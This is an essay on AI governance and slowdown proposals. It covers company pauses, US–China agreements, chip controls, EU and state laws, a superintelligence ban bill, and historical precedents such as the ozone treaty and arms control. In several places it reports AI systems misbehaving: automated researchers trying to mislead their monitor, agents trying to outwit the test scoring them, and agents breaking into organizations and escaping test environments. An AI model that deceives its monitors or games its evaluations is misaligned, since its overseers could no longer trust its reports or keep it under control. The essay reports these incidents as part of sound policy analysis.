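Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and barred the government from blocking models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts Anthropic will keep opposing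 strong laws, and suggests writing the bill Amodei describes to see whether the company supports it.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

The companies respond to demands for a longer pause by arguing that a firm that paused alone would fall behind without making the world safer. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so he considers even six weeks substantial. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep.

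So far, pausing seems to have hurt Anthropic less than this argument suggests. Amodei says that holding back Mythos for four months probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Yet in September Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic could evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks or months. A year's delay would be much harder to withstand, because it would be longer than Anthropic's lead over either its American or its Chinese rivals.

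Whether losing the lead would matter for safety depends partly on Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place." But Amodei concedes in his November essay that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. If he is right, a company that fell behind by pausing would lose some but not all of its influence over its rivals.

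## What governments have agreed and enacted

A government can restrain every developer on its territory at once, which a company pausing alone cannot do, and the United States and China together could restrain nearly all frontier development. A verified slowdown would need a shared limit, knowledge of where AI chips are, inspections, the power to stop a training run, and consequences for violations. By early December 2026, only parts of this existed.

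| What a slowdown needs | In law | Voluntary | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared limit | Nothing | A US–China promise of "joint guardrails" | A US ban on superintelligence | An agreed ceiling on capabilities or compute |
| Knowledge of where the chips are | US export licenses for chips sold to China | Nothing | The registers in MIRI's treaty and Plan A | A record that both countries can check |
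| Inspection | EU power to test models sold in Europe | Sharing models with the US government before release; outside auditors | Federal testing in the US | Inspectors who work in both countries |
| Power to stop a training run | None in the EU's AI Act or in California's law | Companies' own pauses | A US pause on advanced AI | An authority that covers both countries |
| Consequences for breach | EU and state fines | Bad publicity | Prison terms and forced closure of companies | Penalties for a country that cheats |

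The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese company by ordering it to, and an American president might have emergency powers to do the same. But neither government has a way to show the other that it has done so.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The dialogue's name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

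On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major action. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi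 would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The two leaders expect to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time this year.

These agreements mostly address dangers other than losing control of a superintelligence. Keeping people in charge of weapons reduces the risk that a faulty system starts a war, but a superintelligence could escape control without being given a weapon. The incident channel comes closer to what a slowdown needs. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a quick warning could help the other country defend itself and persuade it that the attack was an accident. However, a government can only pass on what its companies have noticed, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to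 Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

An exchange of testing methods might be the most useful part. Inspectors from two countries could not enforce a limit on AI capabilities unless they agreed on how to measure them, and their governments can start working on a shared method before either accepts a limit.

### Chips

US chip policy has so far aimed to keep the country ahead of China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get a license for. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those for foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

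The American government can learn something about where chips go from license records, and Plan A would use sales records to find chips already in use. But Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply. As China makes more of its own chips, American records will cover a smaller share of its chips, and a deal would depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If so, there is still time to negotiate while most of the world's best chips come from a few suppliers that answer to the United States and its allies.

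### The September debate at the United Nations

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026) recounts these events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which he runs.

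Trump told the assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration had already rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February. The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the council cannot impose a limit on either of them.

Trump opposes global rules, but he could still make a deal with China. In Shenzhen he said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), and a day later he announced the joint guardrails. He seems to object mainly to international institutions. That is less of an obstacle to Plan A and MIRI's treaty, which both begin with an agreement between the two leading countries, than it would be to a UN agency. But in the Shenzhen speech he also opposed anything that would "control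 or stifle" the technology, which a slowdown is meant to do.

### Voluntary rules in the United States

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government did not publish the framework it would use to review the models, and on September 9 ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Secrecy may protect details that would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what would make a model fail the review, so a foreign government could not rely on the review as evidence of American restraint.

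On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

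An external auditor might catch a company that ignores its own safety procedures, which is valuable because many of the promises described above lapsed unnoticed or changed under pressure. But none of these steps limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, so a company could comply with the whole accord and still race to build more capable models.

Several members of Congress want compulsory rules, but none of the three proposals below is law. Senate bill S. 2938 would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to an unofficial summary on Congress Docket. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act provides for independent organizations to verify what developers do, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

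### Europe and the states

The European Union has the strongest binding powers outside China. Under its AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass that threshold, so the Commission may hear of a large training run before it ends. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

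Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's main weakness as part of a slowdown is that it regulates products. It generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it excludes military uses. An American company that trained a powerful model and used it only in the United States, to build a successor, would be largely beyond the Commission's reach. People who fear recursive self-improvement worry about this situation.

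California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside companies. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

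The law makes a company's voluntary promise binding for as long as the promise stays in the company's framework. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The fine is tiny for a company that raised $81 billion by selling shares.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

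The EU's duties begin at ten times the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and California's begin at a hundred times. Developers above the EU and California thresholds have to write reports and manage risks, but they don't need permission to start training.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate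 death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent other countries from building it.

Of the proposals before Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to MIRI's treaty, but its definitions need work. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, this might ban models already on sale. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a narrower ban on AI that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

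The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions. Existing models can deceive, as Anthropic's automated researchers did when they tried to mislead their monitor. Read strictly, the bill would therefore require companies to withdraw or retrain current models, whereas MIRI would let people keep using them. A regulator could probably solve this by setting a threshold for each ability, but that would bring back the problem of finding tests that people can trust.

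Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats will be able to hold hearings, demand documents from companies and decide which bills come to a vote.

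Passing a law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything Congress enacts on AI. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate on safety.

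Trump's position has also shifted a little. After Shenzhen he said he was open to "reasonable" rules as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He might accept compulsory testing on those terms, but a ban would almost certainly have to wait for another president.

### What the public wants

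Polls suggest that many Americans would support a halt, but the result depends on the question. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and support might well have been lower if the question had mentioned losing the lead to China.

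In two sets of polls from 2023, more people supported a pause in AI development than opposed it. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans favored a six-month pause on some kinds of development, depending on the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a somewhat more neutral question and estimated lower support, with 51% in favor of a pause and 25% opposed. Opinion may have changed a great deal since then.

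The elections are weaker evidence. Voters in both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centers, but many communities object to data centers because of noise and pollution, so some of these voters may not care whether one is used to train a superintelligence.

### Too little, or unusually fast

Aguirre welcomed the speeches at the UN but thinks they fall far short. He wants every country to require a license to develop an AI system and another to release it, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and keep companies that don't comply out of its market. Casar says advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. He is right in at least one respect, since an American company needs no permit to train a frontier model, while a food truck usually needs one to open.

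Governments have still moved faster than they usually do when regulating technology. The EU took about three years to adopt its AI Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021, and another two passed before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By comparison, the US–China dialogue, the accord, the UN declaration and the ban bill all came within three months of the Hugging Face attack. Trump rejected guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November.

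Most of the quick steps required little of governments, however, and the ones with legal force took years. AI is developing faster than governments have taken either kind of step. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the act takes effect about a year and a half later. If the world's computing capacity doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in that time.

### Why the administration refuses to slow down

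Trump's main reason is the race. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said in November, and Bessent says the United States must stay ahead. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already called winning the race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. This argument, like Amodei's similar one about authoritarian states, is much weaker against an agreement that slows both countries and preserves the American lead. Trump also claims that the United States leads "by a lot", in which case it could delay somewhat even without an agreement and still be ahead. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at only six or seven months, which would leave room for much less delay.

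Bessent adds that American labs have to stay at the frontier to defend the country against dangerous Chinese models. Better models probably help defenders find and repair security holes. But he also claims, falsely, that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during tests. Staying ahead does not protect against accidents at the leading companies, and may make such accidents more likely if the companies hurry.

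The economic argument against rules is that they could destroy trillions of dollars of value, but that depends on what they restrict. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would give up much of the growth that investors expect from future models. Compulsory testing or a short wait between models would cost far less, and Trump's comments after Shenzhen suggest he may recognize this.

### A pact without trust

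*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries could agree on restraint without trusting each other. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, says each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other is doing the same. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that a pact only needs to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is in each country's interest.

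A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses C if it is caught. If d is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

d > G/(G + C)

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, a detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the loss, inspectors need to catch 91% of cheaters, and if it is 100 times the loss, 99%. A government that believes "whoever wins SI wins" will value the gain so highly that only near-certain detection would deter it. A government that fears losing control of its own secret project will value the gain much less. Evidence of danger therefore makes a pact easier to enforce, even if inspections don't improve.

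Inspectors are also more likely to find a secret project the longer it runs. If they have a 30% chance of discovering it each year, it has a 70% chance of staying hidden for one year but less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten. Plan A estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the 3% figure assumes that the chance of discovery stays the same each year, and a site hidden well enough to escape notice in the first year may well escape it in the tenth.

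Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow or pause specified steps in development, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs include a rapid increase in how much AI research AIs do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in the use of chips. This might be easier to agree on, because neither side has to slow down until the signs appear, and neither benefits from losing control of its systems.

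Some of these signs have arguably appeared already. OpenAI's agents tried to outwit the test that was scoring them, and METR attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. Negotiators would have to either agree to slow down at once or set the thresholds above present levels, and each side would be tempted to set them too high. Most of the signs are also visible only inside companies. Satellites and electricity records may reveal a growing data center, but only someone with access to the research could tell how much of it AIs are doing. Wagman thinks embedded evaluators could supply part of what is needed, though she points out that they don't solve the problem between rival countries.

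A pact would also need a penalty for cheating. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it could not threaten to cut off those chips if China broke the pact. It could offer to sell China better chips in return for inspections and stop selling them if China cheated, but Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell it none.

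## How societies have met comparable dangers

A pact like the one Wagman proposes would require rivals to limit a valuable technology before it has caused a disaster. People have done parts of this before. They have phased out a profitable product worldwide, paused research over a danger nobody had yet observed, inspected a rival's missile bases, and closed much of an economy to save lives. No single case combines all of these.

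### The ozone treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, letting through more ultraviolet light and causing more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the industry disputed the science. A 1985 convention in Vienna committed governments to research without requiring cuts.

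Two months after that convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the readings were so strange that the team first suspected its instruments. NASA's satellites had recorded the hole for years, but software had flagged the data as errors. Industry resistance then collapsed in two years. In September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and a 2016 amendment extended the treaty to another group of gases.

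The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut CFCs alone. Cheating by other countries could therefore reduce America's gain but not turn it into a loss. A country that stopped AI development alone could not be sure of a net gain.

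The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) attributes the treaty's success to its mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly offer access to AI infrastructure before turning to sanctions. A treaty without such penalties is easier to leave. For example, Zaelke notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* that the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect on January 27, 2026.

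The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, but scientists can detect some violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Scientists took about five years to notice the rise even though the gas spreads around the world, and a secret AI training run releases nothing comparable for them to measure.

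CFCs also made up only about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. Frontier models, by contrast, are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a forum essay, warns that the treaty's lessons do not transfer easily even to climate change, which is also caused by gases in the atmosphere.

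### The pause on recombinant DNA

The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. These experiments would have given bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

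Although the danger was hypothetical and nobody had fallen ill, scientists respected the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that depended on the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules in 1976 and could withhold grants from institutions that broke them, but nobody set up an international inspectorate. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH soon relaxed the rules.

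Asilomar is good evidence that experts will stop work over an unproven danger. But the moratorium lasted seven months and covered only a few experiments. It was closer in length to the pauses AI companies made in 2026 than to MIRI's treaty or Plan A. It also cost almost nothing, so little would have been lost if the danger was never real, whereas mistakenly halting AI for decades would be very expensive.

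The Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar produced 23 principles but no moratorium. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a newer "Asilomar process" that would bring AI companies together with governments and weapons experts. It aims for agreement on restraint before militaries come to depend on the technology, because restraint becomes harder afterwards.

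Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* objects that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Berg made a similar point in 2008, writing that most of the scientists at Asilomar worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year after Asilomar.

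### Nuclear arms control

The destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after August 1945, yet the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to agree on their first limit on them. Inspections were a large part of the problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963, the two sides differed on a complete ban on nuclear tests only over the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they banned tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect. Both countries then carried out more tests underground than they had ever carried out before the treaty.

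In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries put several on each missile. The world's stockpile rose from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1972 to about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Real cuts began with the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Disarmament saved money on weapons, so the main drawback for each side was the military advantage it believed it was giving up.

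| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | Expired, though both sides largely kept to it for years |
| ABM Treaty | Defenses against missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
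| START I | Long-range weapons | 1994–2009 | Expired; a successor took effect 14 months later |
| New START | Long-range weapons | 2011–2026 | Expired without a successor |

These records give a rough idea of how long an AI deal might last. Alexander's biggest worry about Plan A is that the deal would break down. The five treaties were in force for a total of about 96 years. The United States withdrew from two, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, so the breakdown rate was 2–3% a year. In the earlier illustration of a fragile slowdown, the rate was 5% and the best planned delay was about seven and a half years. At 2–3%, the best delay would be about nine to ten and a half years. But five treaties between the same two powers are a small sample, and neither power could have won the Cold War by leaving one of them.

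New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the treaty's end mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Russia offered to keep the limits temporarily, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia says that talks must consider British and French weapons, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports. Each additional party makes a deal harder, which is an argument for starting an AI agreement with only two.

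*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That is a much weaker commitment than a limit on warheads.

### What AI writers take from it

Scher and colleagues modeled MIRI's draft on SALT I, the INF Treaty, START I and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that also use the nuclear comparison. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for it, drawing on more than 50 years of inspections under over a dozen agreements. Baker thinks that with the right preparations, verifying limits on AI would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already done.

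Preparing for international inspections takes time. The IAEA's members took 13 years from its founding to settle on a model inspection agreement, according to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the wider system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is moving faster. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes that experts should do the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely.

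Others think the comparison with nuclear arms control is misleading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from an outwardly identical permitted one because the two carried different warheads. No measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This objection applies more strongly to Plan A's ceiling on capabilities than to MIRI's limits on computation.

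*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted in Russian by Minval Politika, adds that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build AI. It also warns that the comparison makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was.

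Arms control and an AI treaty also differ in how much a country could gain by cheating, which may matter more than the other differences. Arms control left both sides with far more weapons than they needed. A country that secretly kept 100 extra warheads under New START would have exceeded its limit by about 6%, which would not have changed either side's ability to destroy the other. Modest inspections were good enough because cheating brought so little. A single secret superintelligence might be decisive, so an AI treaty would need much better detection than the arms control treaties it was modeled on.

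Two hostile governments reached arms control agreements in 1963 and 1972, although critics used to joke that countries could agree on arms control only when relations were so good that they didn't need it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that pursuing restraint can itself improve relations. The 1963 and 1972 agreements support this, and they suggest that the modest US–China agreements of 2026 could lead to something larger.

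### Covid-19

The response to Covid-19 shows how much people will give up, and how quickly, when the danger is clear. On March 16, 2020, modelers at Imperial College London estimated that about 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody changed their behavior. By early April more than 40 states had told residents to stay at home. No treaty was necessary, because a country that slowed the virus mainly protected its own people. Police issued some fines but mostly relied on people to comply.

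American output fell by about 2% in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, although forecasters had expected it to grow by about 2%. The country therefore gave up roughly 4% of a year's GDP, or $860 billion, which is ten times the share that the Apollo program took at its peak. At $10 million a life, the loss was worth bearing if it prevented at least 86,000 deaths. Covid-19 still killed about 350,000 Americans that year. Jones cites this sacrifice in arguing for spending on AI safety, since the risk of death from Covid-19 was only about 0.3%, lower than many estimates of the risk from AI.

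The comparison with COVID-19 lockdowns overstates what governments can ask for. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Most people stayed away because they were afraid of infection. Nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligence by staying at home, so governments would have to impose a slowdown in AI development without that voluntary cooperation.

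Restraint during the COVID-19 pandemic was short-lived in the United States. Most states lifted their stay-at-home orders by June 2020, and the measures became bitterly partisan. The scientific response was more successful. More than $10 billion of federal money supported the vaccine effort, and the United States authorized the first vaccine 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. An alignment program on the same scale would have no equivalent of the clinical trials that clearly showed whether the vaccines worked.

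Plans were a poor guide to how countries would fare in the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness, but the United States went on to record more deaths than any other country. This is a reason to be cautious about Yudkowsky's claim that surviving worlds have plans, and about grading AI companies on the plans they publish.

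### Which conditions AI shares

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons | Covid-19 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm before people acted | A hole in the ozone layer | None | Two ruined cities | Rising deaths | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Substitute | Other chemicals | Safer experiments | The weapons each side kept | Remote work, then vaccines | Existing AI models |
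| Who had to hold back | A few chemical producers | Some hundreds of scientists | Mainly two governments | Nearly everyone | A few AI companies and chip suppliers |
| Military value | Little | Some | Very high | Little | High |
| Commercial stakes | Small | Almost none yet | Small | Much of the economy | Trillions of dollars |

AI compares best with CFCs on the number of parties involved. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines is a tighter bottleneck than governments had for CFCs. Existing AI models are an imperfect substitute for new ones, but DuPont had no full replacement for CFCs on sale when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop one. A halt to new frontier models might likewise push companies to find more uses for existing ones, though these could not cure diseases as Bostrom hopes a superintelligence would.

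It is harder to judge how much a response depends on visible harm. Chatham House (2026) finds that lasting rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster, such as Chernobyl or the financial crisis of 2007–08. According to the essay in *Foreign Affairs*, AI systems escaping their test environments are unlikely to create enough pressure, because the incidents did little damage and are remote from most people's lives. Asilomar shows that people can act without a disaster, but only when acting requires little sacrifice. Ozone is an intermediate case, since one country made a small sacrifice based on theory alone, but the world as a whole waited until the ozone hole was discovered.

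Compared with earlier dangers, the biggest obstacles to controlling AI are its military value and the money at stake, and no earlier response had to overcome both. Nuclear weapons were militarily vital, but hardly anyone made a fortune from them, and CFCs were profitable but useless in an arms race. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

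### A ban that failed

Precedents can easily be chosen to suit a conclusion, and three of the four above are known largely because they achieved something. CNAS (2022), a study by an American think tank, finds a mixed record for limits on weapons. The ban on permanently blinding lasers, which armies could do without, has worked remarkably well. Attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime because submarines and bombers looked like ways to win.

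The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to the proposed AI treaties because it bans a whole category of technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other countries signed it in April 1972. In 1974, the year of Berg's moratorium, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that developed biological weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and used the new genetic methods to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, but the organizers left military uses off the agenda, and the meeting's rules could not bind a secret program.

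In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

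Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, kept its main secrets for 15 years. If a project has an even chance of staying hidden that long, its risk of exposure is about 4.5% a year. At that rate, a secret AI project would have a 63% chance of staying hidden for the decade or so that Plan A estimates it would need. Chips and power lines may be easier to find than fermenters, which are also used to make vaccines, and Plan A would have inspectors. But Biopreparat had 40,000 people, far more than a hidden AI laboratory would need, and for most of that time no insider exposed it to the West.

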